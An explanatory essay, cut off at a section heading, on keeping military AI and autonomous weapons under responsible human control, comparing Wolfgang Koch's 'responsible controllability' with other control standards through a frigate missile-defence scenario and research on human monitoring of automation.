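# Keeping Military AI Under Responsible Human Control: Mastery Under Stress, Design Principles, and Superior Information and Options

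## Three tasks for keeping military AI under human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to merge sensor data into a picture of the battlefield, to recommend targets and to steer uncrewed vehicles and weapons. Keeping such systems under responsible human control is both a legal and an engineering problem. Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, has worked on the engineering problem for years, mostly in connection with a planned European air combat system. He calls his goal "responsible controllability", meaning that identifiable people should be able to understand a military AI system, direct it and answer for its use.

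One decision that such a system would have to support arises when an air commander has orders to knock out an enemy's air defences. Uncrewed aircraft fly ahead of the pilots with cameras and with receivers for radar and radio signals. Software analyses what they collect and, on the commander's screen, labels a vehicle at the edge of a village as part of an air-defence unit, with a level of certainty. The commander has a few minutes to decide whether to attack. The vehicle can shoot down the pilots coming up behind if the label is right, but an attack could kill a lorry driver if it is wrong. The village and the time limit are fictional, but *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) describes a mission of this kind, and Koch discussed its scenarios with officers of the German Air Force.

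So far the software has been a decision aid that informs or recommends, and a person does the rest. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Military Weapons Systems*, a position paper by the Fraunhofer institutes that do defence research (Fraunhofer VVS), makes a related distinction between assistant systems and supervisory control. An assistant system takes in sensor data and gives the operator a picture of the situation to base decisions on. Under supervisory control, the machine acts on its surroundings directly while the operator gives it tasks and monitors it. A commander may well encounter both in one mission.

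The judgement about the vehicle is one step in what armed forces call the targeting cycle. They find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide on it, attack it and then assess the effect. The American strategist John Boyd described a more general loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Koch (2024) adds assessment at the end and expects AI to drive the whole loop "at machine speed". In the example, the camera footage is the observation, the software's label and the commander's doubts about it are part of orienting, and the order to attack or hold fire is the decision. Once software has sped up observation, the human decision becomes the slow step.

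Three terms describe where people stand in that loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can step in. These terms are not always used consistently. Koch's 2024 essay describes a system that makes combat decisions automatically and an operator who can overrule it. He calls that operator the human in the loop, but under the usual definitions the operator is on the loop. Fraunhofer VVS holds that simply answering yes or no to a machine's proposal falls short of effective control, because the person has to be able to understand and judge the entire situation.

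Keisinger and Koch, in *Defence and responsibility*, treat responsibility as more basic than either position in the loop. They accept automated defence where humans react too slowly or there is too much data, as long as people set the rules and can judge whether those rules suit the purpose. In the 2022 paper, Koch adds that a distinct "somebody" must always be responsible. This is one of several competing standards of control.

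### The tasks and their origin

In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Koch breaks responsible controllability into three tasks for systems engineers. The first is to design automation so that people are mentally and emotionally able to master each situation. The second is to identify technical design principles that make responsible use easier. The third is to guarantee that the people in charge always have "full superiority of information, decision-making, and options of action".

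Mastery means the commander can doubt the label even while afraid for the pilots. Design principles applied years earlier determine whether the screen and the weapon allow for that doubt. Superiority means the commander knows enough about the vehicle and has alternatives to firing, such as sending a second sensor or routing the pilots around it.

Koch developed these ideas around the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a Franco-German project that Spain later joined. The plan combined a new crewed fighter, uncrewed "remote carriers" to protect and assist it, and a "combat cloud", the network that collects, checks and distributes data among them. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported in June that the two governments had agreed to scrap the joint fighter after months of dispute over specifications and control. France now wants to build its own fighter. Its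 air force chief still hopes to develop the combat cloud with Germany, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). Germany intends to decide how to proceed in the first quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, citing the aviation outlet AeroTime.

The three tasks may still apply after the collapse, because Koch requires the cloud's architecture to support responsible use, and the cloud may survive. Keisinger and Koch's premise that a crewed aircraft would be at the center of the system is now less secure, since Chancellor Friedrich Merz has questioned whether developing such a fighter still makes sense for Germany.

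Airbus, the German prime contractor, and Fraunhofer set up an expert commission to accompany the project, officially on the responsible use of technologies. Koch helped initiate it and is co-chair, according to his biography at the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Members come from ministries, the armed forces, universities, think tanks and political foundations. Koch and Keisinger, who managed the FCAS campaign at Airbus, write that members answer only to their own conscience, which is a good rule. Still, Airbus hoped to build the system and Fraunhofer does research for it. Fraunhofer FKIE also took a contract from Airbus to develop a demonstrator of explainable AI with the company DMI. The tasks therefore came from inside the programme they were supposed to constrain, though that does not make them wrong.

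The moral vocabulary is much older than FCAS. Wolf von Baudissin (1907–1993) shaped the ethic of the Bundeswehr, the armed forces that West Germany founded in the 1950s as a break with the army of the Nazi state. He argued that the deadlier and more far-reaching a weapon is, the more the people behind it need to know what they are doing. A soldier without moral commitment risked becoming "a mere functionary of violence".

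The Bundeswehr calls its ethic *Innere Führung*, roughly "leadership from within". Koch describes its practical side in an article for the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2021). A superior sets the goal, usually with a time frame and the necessary means. Subordinates choose how to reach it and report back so that the superior can correct them. Koch wants digital systems to fit this way of leading. The idea is appealing because a commander who delegates a task to software also sets a goal and expects a report. But the parallel fails when something goes wrong, because a superior can call a lieutenant to account for misreading an order, and nobody can do that with a string of commands that a program has generated.

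### Help for the mind and help for the will

Koch sorts the machine's functions by the human faculty they serve. Cognitive assistance helps people perceive by fusing sensor data, observers' reports and background knowledge into a picture of the situation, such as the one on the commander's screen with the framed vehicle. Volitive assistance helps people carry out what they have decided by turning an overall decision into a chain of automatic commands. If the commander ordered an attack, volitive software would send a remote carrier, point its sensors, control the weapon and collect images showing what it hit.

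The division took time to settle. In *FCAS*, Koch (2019) still wrote of "cognitive machines" that strengthened both perception and action, with AI fusing the data and "technical autonomy" automating what followed. The unusual word "volitive" probably comes partly from a sentence he repeatedly quotes from the *Concept of the Bundeswehr*, the ministry's 2018 statement of the forces' purpose. The sentence lists two marks of military leadership: the personal responsibility of decision-makers and the implementation of their will in every situation.

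Koch insists that a person must stand between the picture and the chain of commands, because only persons perceive intelligently and act responsibly. He calls a person "somebody" and a machine "something", and holds that no technical progress will change this. Following the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, he suggests that AI might better stand for "artificial instinct". Responsibility, in his account, presupposes free will and the ability to answer to a judge. He argues from Aristotle, Christian thought and the German constitution, and offers no experimental support. His engineering takes this view of persons as a premise, so anyone who rejects it has to ask how much of the rest is still valid.

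Most of it does, I think one could say, though the two halves of the claim are not equally strong.

The half about perception is harder to defend than the half about responsibility. Koch writes in the Böll article that algorithms can often infer a reliable picture faster, more completely and more precisely than people can. He responds to this difficulty in a 2020 paper, *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*, where he says that awareness arises in the minds of decision-makers and does not consist of symbols on a screen. Fraunhofer VVS bases the half about responsibility on the fact that people program and employ these systems, so the legal consequences have to fall on people.

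The person must still make a judgement, and Koch asks how to decide well according to what one recognises as true. He calls awareness true when it matches the actual situation, and a choice good when it matches the norms. The commander can therefore fail by believing a wrong label or by ordering an unlawful attack on a correctly labelled vehicle.

### How the wording shifts

Koch has restated his tasks several times, and the versions do not quite match.

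| Text | Mastery | Design principles | Superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch, 2020 | People always master cognitive tools "mentally and emotionally" | For the responsible use of volitive tools | Absent |
| Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2021 | People remain masters of their tools "intellectually and morally" | For the responsible use of AI | Absent |
| Koch, 2022, abstract | People master each situation mentally and emotionally | For the responsible use of AI in defence | Information, decision-making, options of action |
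| Koch, 2022, body | The task for cognitive assistance | The question that frames both tasks | The task for volitive assistance: information, options of action |
| Koch, 2024 | People master each situation mentally and "psychologically" | For AI-supported command and for teams of crewed and uncrewed systems | Information, decision-making, execution of action |

The abstract of the 2022 paper lists three tasks, but the body lists only two, one for each kind of assistance, and treats the search for design principles as the question both should answer. This difference matters most to people who have to build these systems. The body's pairing is awkward because it assigns superiority of information to volitive assistance, although information comes from sensors and data fusion, which are cognitive assistance. It also assigns mastery to cognitive assistance, although mastery matters for volitive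 assistance too. A team that worked from the body alone could test whether the commander stays calm when looking at the situation picture and never test what happens once the automatic chain of commands is running, when there may be only seconds left to stop it.

The three-task version is the safer one to work from, and it seems to be the one that remained in use. *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion* (2023) repeats it with "ethically critical applications" in place of defence. The IEEE AESS lecture abstract *AI for Aerospace and Electronic Systems* does the same, almost word for word.

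In 2024 "emotionally" became "psychologically". Koch does not explain the change, which may only be a choice of English word. But "emotionally" refers directly to fear and anger, whereas "psychologically" is nearly redundant alongside "mentally". An engineer could satisfy the later wording by measuring mental workload, without checking whether a frightened commander can still distrust what the screen shows. The earlier word sets a stricter requirement and fits Koch's wish to confront soldiers with realistic stress.

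The change from "options of action" to "execution of action" has larger consequences. Options are the courses a commander can still choose between, while execution is control over the course already chosen. A commander with a perfectly reliable stop button but only one plan controls execution and has hardly any options.

### Superiority over whom?

The task refers to "full superiority" without specifying over whom or what. Koch could mean that people stay superior to the machine, or that they are superior to the opponent.

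The 2024 wording suggests superiority over the machine rather than over an enemy. Human decision-makers "in such support systems" should "still" have superiority, which sounds like a position that people hold now and might lose to their own tools. The verb "guarantee" also supports this reading, since no engineer can guarantee an advantage over an enemy who is trying to take it away.

The military vocabulary favours the reading in which superiority means superiority over the opponent. Elsewhere in the 2022 paper, Koch writes that information superiority and "decision dominance" decide whether a mission succeeds. Fraunhofer VVS describes forces gaining superiority of information, using it to gain superiority of command, and finally achieving superiority in combat by planning and acting faster and more precisely than the other side. In an interview with Dickmann (2026), Koch calls the information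 advantage "a prerequisite for decision and effect superiority". His texts support both readings, and he may never have felt a need to separate them.

A builder needs to distinguish superiority over the machine from superiority over the opponent, because a commander can have either without the other. Superiority over the machine has to mean something closer to authority with insight. The commander can find out why the software marked the vehicle, has information about the mission that the software lacks, and makes the final decision. It cannot mean holding more data than the machine, because Koch introduces cognitive assistance precisely to handle volumes of data that people cannot. Superiority over the opponent means knowing more that bears on the decision, knowing it sooner, and having more options left.

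An example with invented numbers shows how they conflict. Suppose the vehicle will drive off in ten minutes. The software needs one minute to mark it and a weapon needs four to arrive, which leaves five for the decision. Checking the label with a second sensor takes seven. A commander who insists on the check keeps the advantage over the software but loses the target, while one who approves after thirty seconds hits the target in time but has to trust the label. The conflict is real, but its severity depends on preparation before the mission. If planners had placed the second sensor nearby beforehand, so that the check took four minutes, the commander could have checked the label and still hit the target.

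The two readings therefore call for work at different stages. Superiority over the machine depends on how designers divide tasks between crew and software, and on whether the crew can follow and contradict the software under stress. It also depends on training and tests that would expose approval given only as a formality, and on supervision once the system is in use. Superiority over the opponent depends on gathering better information, protecting it from deception, and keeping more than one usable option open until the moment of decision. Law and rules of engagement (a military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force) affect both. A rule in the software restrains the machine, but it can also take an option away from a commander whose opponent ignores the rule.

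## Choosing the standard of control a system must meet

Koch wants a distinct person to answer for whatever a military system does. Three alternative standards are better known. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a United Nations expert group has worked on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A designer must prove something different to meet each standard, even though the phrases sound interchangeable.

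A warship's missile defence shows how the standards differ, because few people want to ban it even though it can attack without anyone's approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that a frigate is escorting merchant ships through a strait when its captain learns that a coastal battery is about to fire. She switches the defence system to automatic for ten minutes. It shoots at anything approaching below 500 metres and faster than 100 metres per second, while an officer watches the radar picture and can stop it. A missile that comes over the horizon 24 kilometres away at 300 metres per second arrives in 80 seconds. That may be enough time to ask the captain about one missile, but not about eight from two directions.

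### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law binds the captain regardless of which standard her navy prefers. She must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. These duties rest on people and states, not on software. But no treaty spells out how much control a person must have over each shot, and the four standards are competing answers to that question.

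The law also applies long before the ship sails. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers cannot foresee this particular convoy, so their approval is worth little unless it comes with conditions, such as a maximum duration or a ban on automatic mode near civil air routes. The designer has to supply the test results that support those conditions and build settings that let the crew follow them.

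Each state conducts its own reviews. The United States has not joined the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Türkiye has not joined either, and according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said in September that states would review weapons according to their own obligations.

Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a US memorandum on counter-drone weapons. Under the memorandum, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and the services should not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The limit on repeat reviews makes sense for identical hardware, but for software that changes every few months,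 its effect depends heavily on who decides which changes are material.

### Meaningful human control

British campaigners brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate around 2013. They had noticed that a person can approve every attack without controlling any of them, for example if they have only a few seconds per decision and no information except what the machine provides. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the UN experts in March that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control. It said that a key component of that control is users' functional understanding of the system.

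In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly by setting two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do, or be in a position to, and must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

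Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. If the frigate's software holds fire because an approaching aircraft is a passenger plane, it tracks the captain's reasons for sparing civilians, even if nobody intervenes. An officer with a hand on the stop switch adds little control if neither he nor the software can tell the plane from a missile. The standard therefore allows more automation than the slogan suggests, but is much stricter about sensor quality.

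A designer can test tracking by changing one morally relevant fact at a time. Testers replace the missile with a jet, then switch off the jet's transponder (the device that identifies it to radar), and see whether the system holds fire or hands the decision back. For tracing, the designer needs evidence that a particular person understood the version of the software that was running. These conditions help less when people's reasons conflict. A captain who wants to save her ship and a designer who wanted to spare every doubtful aircraft would set the software differently, and the standard of "relevant moral reasons" gives no way to choose between them.

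### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase is deliberately vague, and there is a good argument for that. A commander may exercise more judgment by choosing the right ten minutes for automatic mode than by approving eight shots in a panic, so requiring approval of each shot could make matters worse.

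The directive also sets out a procedure, which the other standards largely lack. FAS reported in 2012 that the directive's guidelines aim to make failures that cause unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The listed causes range from human error and faulty code to enemy cyber attacks. A designer therefore has to show how the system could fail and how far the damage would spread. According to Army Recognition, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for a specific exemption. One exemption, in the directive since 2012, covers operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets. The frigate's system would probably qualify, but its crew would still have to use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of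 engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the policy's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the policy does not prohibit any particular weapon and does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments. The department also decides for itself what level of judgment is appropriate, and outsiders usually cannot check its decision.

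The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The department seems not to have published an update by late November. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without making it public. In July, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would write design and safety requirements into statute, but the bill has only reached committee.

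Designers can already use two provisions of the memorandum. The first defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is much narrower than Koch's responsible controllability, in which people also understand the system and answer for it, although the memorandum separately holds commanders accountable. Corrective action is also too late once the frigate has shot down a passenger aircraft, so a designer would have to show how quickly a correction takes effect. Under the second provision, no company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault in the frigate's system could not switch it off remotely and would have to persuade the navy to do so.

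In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how forces choose targets. It did not announce the revision, which Bloomberg described in a report that NDTV carried in June. In a new chapter on the future, its planners foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions in current systems. They say the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems. They also warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not include any. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tools they use.

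A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official spoke about the present, so both statements can be true. But ship-defence guns have had automatic modes for decades, and whether they contradict the official depends mostly on whether one calls their software AI. The doctrine would change what a designer has to prove. If the human only monitors, the designer has to show that a person would notice a wrong attack in time to stop it, and a well-designed approval screen doesn't show that.

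### Context-appropriate judgement and control

The third standard grew out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on a "rolling text" of possible rules. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The phrase was still in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) a year later.

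It appeals because the control needed to protect civilians varies with the place and the target. Ten minutes of automatic fire might endanger nobody in an empty ocean but could be reckless beside a busy airport. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise their judgement before the system selects a target. Automatic ship defence is acceptable only if the answer is yes.

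The drafts also contain measures that an engineer can use. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the experts' draft report of July 2026 prohibited the use of these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. The ICRC also lists requirements for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep two further measures, which allow only people to change the system's targets or the limits of its mission and require that people be able to switch it off. On the frigate, the software therefore may not extend the ten minutes or widen the speed limits by itself, even if more missiles are on the way.

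The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, but it may have dropped the adjective about context. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch spoke of control and human judgment, without mentioning context, when presenting the report the following week. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". If the word is missing before "control", a state could argue that software exercises the control. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental.

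Before the adoption, in den Bosch also explained which systems the text covers. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or primary function, so a navy could not exempt the frigate by calling its weapon defensive. He also distinguished between a group of targets that people have selected, such as a particular formation, and a category from which the system selects targets. The frigate's system may fall outside the definition if the officer marks eight incoming missiles for it to deal with, but it falls inside if it shoots at anything low and fast. Türkiye then recorded its understanding that the text permits autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised in advance, including for self-protection, and does not require constant direct control.

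### Accountable responsibility

Koch's "accountable responsibility" first establishes who answers for the system, and then how much that person must do by hand. It therefore allows automated defence under rules that people have set and can judge. This is probably the most natural standard for the frigate, because requiring human approval of every shot could get the ship sunk, and sailors already expect a captain to answer for things she did not do personally.

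The designer has to provide rules that the captain can read and judge, and a record that links each shot to the settings in force and the person who switched on automatic mode. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, also require that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system when it occurs, which a record alone would not let them do.

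A navy can easily hold a captain responsible for a system she has never understood. For this reason, Stop Killer Robots reverses Koch's order and puts control first, arguing that nobody can be meaningfully responsible without it. Koch's first task, mental and emotional mastery, partly answers this objection, but only if a navy adopts his whole programme. A ministry that adopts the phrase "accountable responsibility" without requiring mastery gets a standard that almost any weapon could meet.

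### Where the verdicts part

Each standard would probably allow the ten minutes if the crew is well trained, the software can tell aircraft from missiles and no civilians fly nearby. Their verdicts differ once something is wrong. In the first variation, a business jet with a broken transponder descends towards an airfield behind the ship, and the software cannot distinguish it from a missile. In the second, an update has changed how the software treats unidentified aircraft and nobody on board knows, but only missiles appear that day. In the third, the captain extends automatic mode to fast boats because the enemy is attacking with ordinary crewed motorboats. No court has ruled on such a case, so the verdicts below are inferences from the standards.

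| Standard | Jet approaches | Crew unaware of update | Crewed motorboats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Fails tracking | Fails tracing | Campaigners reject it; the philosophers' conditions leave it open |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Depends on testing and the captain's care | Probably fails on training | Possible, perhaps after senior review |
| Context-appropriate judgement and control | Fails if air traffic was foreseeable | Probably fails, since nobody can anticipate the effects | Depends on who else uses the water |
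| Accountable responsibility | Passes if the captain answers for the rules | Passes on paper, fails if she must be able to judge the rules | Passes if she answers for the rules |

The case of the jet shows that the standards apply to different things. Tracking applies to the system's behaviour and fails as soon as the software cannot respond to a civilian aircraft. The American standard and the context-appropriate one depend more on what people knew and did beforehand. Under either, the captain might be excused if the airfield had closed and she had checked. Under Koch's standard, she could use the system and would be held accountable afterwards. That may be enough for a military court, but accountability after the fact would not protect the jet. His requirement for suitable rules gives some protection, since a limit of 100 metres per second is a poor rule near an airfield.

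The problem with the update is harder to spot because nothing bad happens, so a navy that counted only wrong shots would record a success. The tracing condition still fails, because no one on board understands what the system would have done with an aircraft. The shipyard's programmers might understand the new software, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the responsible person to be a designer. But a programmer on land who knows nothing about the strait can hardly judge what the update would do there. The practical remedy is to lock automatic mode after an update until the captain has seen a list of changed behaviours and tried them in a simulation.

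On the boats, campaigners and governments differ more than the four phrases do. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. It would allow the rest to target only military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. A motorboat becomes a military objective only through its use, and it can become a civilian boat again before the shot arrives. The experts removed the "by nature" limit from their text, and in August the ICRC asked them to restore it. To satisfy the ICRC, a designer would have to leave boats out of automatic mode altogether, even though a boat full of explosives can sink a frigate.

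The ICRC's wider position goes further still, calling for effective human supervision, limits on the duration, scale and area of operation, and use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present (ICRC, 2026). Read literally, the last condition would forbid the frigate from using automatic mode in the convoy it is there to protect.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

States took up the experts' report at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.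 But the CCW decides by consensus, so a handful of opponents can block a mandate despite this support.

The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. They are to recommend its legal form in 2028, according to A News. The mandate is to "develop" the instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

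Russia's delegate explained his country's objections at the September meeting, saying that existing law fully applies and that he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. He called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted to leave its forms and methods to each state. On that view, each state may decide whether to adopt any of the four standards. RTS reported that the United States also opposed a binding instrument. In March, bdnews24 (2026) had described both countries as arguing that existing law suffices. They can share that position without agreeing on a standard of control. The US has a detailed internal procedure and wants to remain free to revise it, while Russia offered the meeting no comparable standard.

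A shipyard that starts on a frigate now therefore has to choose a standard before the law settles, and the ship may serve for thirty years. The tracking and tracing conditions are the best basis for its tests, because they expose both the radar's confusion of a jet with a missile and the unnoticed update, which a purely procedural standard can miss. The ICRC's limits work better as settings that let the crew restrict target types, area and duration. The builder can also block boats as targets with a separate lock, which the navy removes only if its lawyers agree. Such settings cost little at the design stage and make it easier to comply if a binding protocol arrives after 2028. A radar that cannot tell a business jet from a missile is a much more expensive mistake, and changing the rules of engagement later will not fix it.

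## Deciding what people do and what the machine does

After a shipyard settles on a standard of control, it has to divide the work between crew and software, which engineers call function allocation. They list the functions in the targeting cycle and set a degree of automation for each. A single label for the whole system, such as "human in the loop", is too coarse because the same system can search for targets almost entirely by itself and leave the decision to attack almost entirely to people.

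The usual vocabulary comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four stages of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. Slides from NASA illustrate this with collision warnings for pilots. To help assess the situation, a system with little automation shows all nearby aircraft, while a more automated one shows only the most likely threat. To help decide what to do, a less automated system offers a choice between climbing and turning left, while a more automated one tells the pilot to climb and may carry out the manoeuvre itself.

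For decisions, the three researchers use a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores people. If the operator does nothing, a weapon at level 5 holds fire and one at level 6 shoots, even though the two levels can look almost the same on a screen.

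One possible allocation for the suspected air-defence vehicle at the village differs a good deal from one for a ship under missile attack:

| Function | Stage | Vehicle at the village | Missiles approaching a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Acquiring | Software searches, crew can redirect sensors | Software searches |
| Identify | Analysing | Software suggests a label, commander checks it | Software classifies by speed and course, and marks doubtful cases |
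| Track | Acquiring and analysing | Software | Software |
| Decide | Deciding | Software offers options, commander chooses | Software decides within preset limits, operator can veto |
| Attack | Acting | Software carries out the approved attack | Software launches and guides interceptors |
| Assess | Acquiring and analysing | Commander judges the images | Software reports hits, crew reviews them later |

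To fill in such a table, a designer needs to know how much time is available for each function, how long a trained person would take to perform it, who would notice a failure, and what happens if nobody acts. Holding fire is usually a tolerable default at the village, where the commander can still route the pilots around the vehicle, but at sea it may mean losing the ship. The designer also has to add up the times along the whole chain, because six functions that each look manageable may together take longer than the missile takes to reach the ship.

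### Why people make poor monitors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses examples from process plants and cockpits to explain why automating whatever software can do and leaving people to watch tends to fail. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate, often the hardest ones, and get little support in doing them.

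Watching is itself one of the hard tasks. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The frigate captain has to watch automatic fire for only ten minutes, well within the half hour, but people at a base that expects an attack at any time for months have to watch for far longer.

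Taking over from the machine is harder still. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time something unusual goes wrong and the job requires more skill than normal. Operators who control a plant by hand sometimes arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has been monitoring and must step in quickly has no such preparation and acts on minimal information. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

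Having a person monitor a computer also poses a logical problem, because engineers install the computer to decide faster and take more into account than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The problem is worse, according to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), when society still holds the passive monitor responsible for the results. Air-defence officers monitor passively and are still held responsible.

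### What the experiments found

Bainbridge argued mostly from industrial experience. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which Johnson (2025) still cites as evidence of a clear trade-off, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means performance always improved as automation increased, −1 means it always got worse, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

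| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped people while it worked and left them worse off when it stopped. The researchers compared this to taller trees falling farther, and it became known as the "lumberjack effect." The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

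The trade-off was steepest where the machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In the six experiments where it did so, the average tau was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second average seems to rest on only two of the six, however, because the individual results suggest that the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. The distinction between analysing and choosing is still worth a designer's attention, because a weapon that marks targets crosses that line when it also assigns interceptors.

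None of these numbers measures how much performance fell. Tau measures how consistently one ranking follows another, so a designer cannot convert −0.34 into a number of missed missiles. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to do the whole job by hand afterwards. A weapon that mistakes a jet for a missile, however, keeps running, and nothing alerts the operator to take over.

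In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) studied this in more detail in a simulation with 30 participants. People benefited most when the machine carried out actions for them, but this also made it harder for them to recover when it failed. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved awareness, which fits poorly with the later warning about machines that choose. Even without a failure, performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer drew up the options together than when either did it alone, so sharing every task equally isn't a safe compromise.

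Researchers also dispute whether the trade-off applies to experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the predictions with experienced operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures could not support such a strong conclusion. In a further exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that the field should move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

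An air-defence crew has more in common with those experienced operators than with students, so a navy should not assume that its crew would cope badly. But running an industrial process is very different from shooting down missiles. A navy can best use the trade-off as a reason to rehearse the failure of each automated function, especially the one that makes decisions, and to measure how well the crew recovers.

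### A budget of fifty seconds

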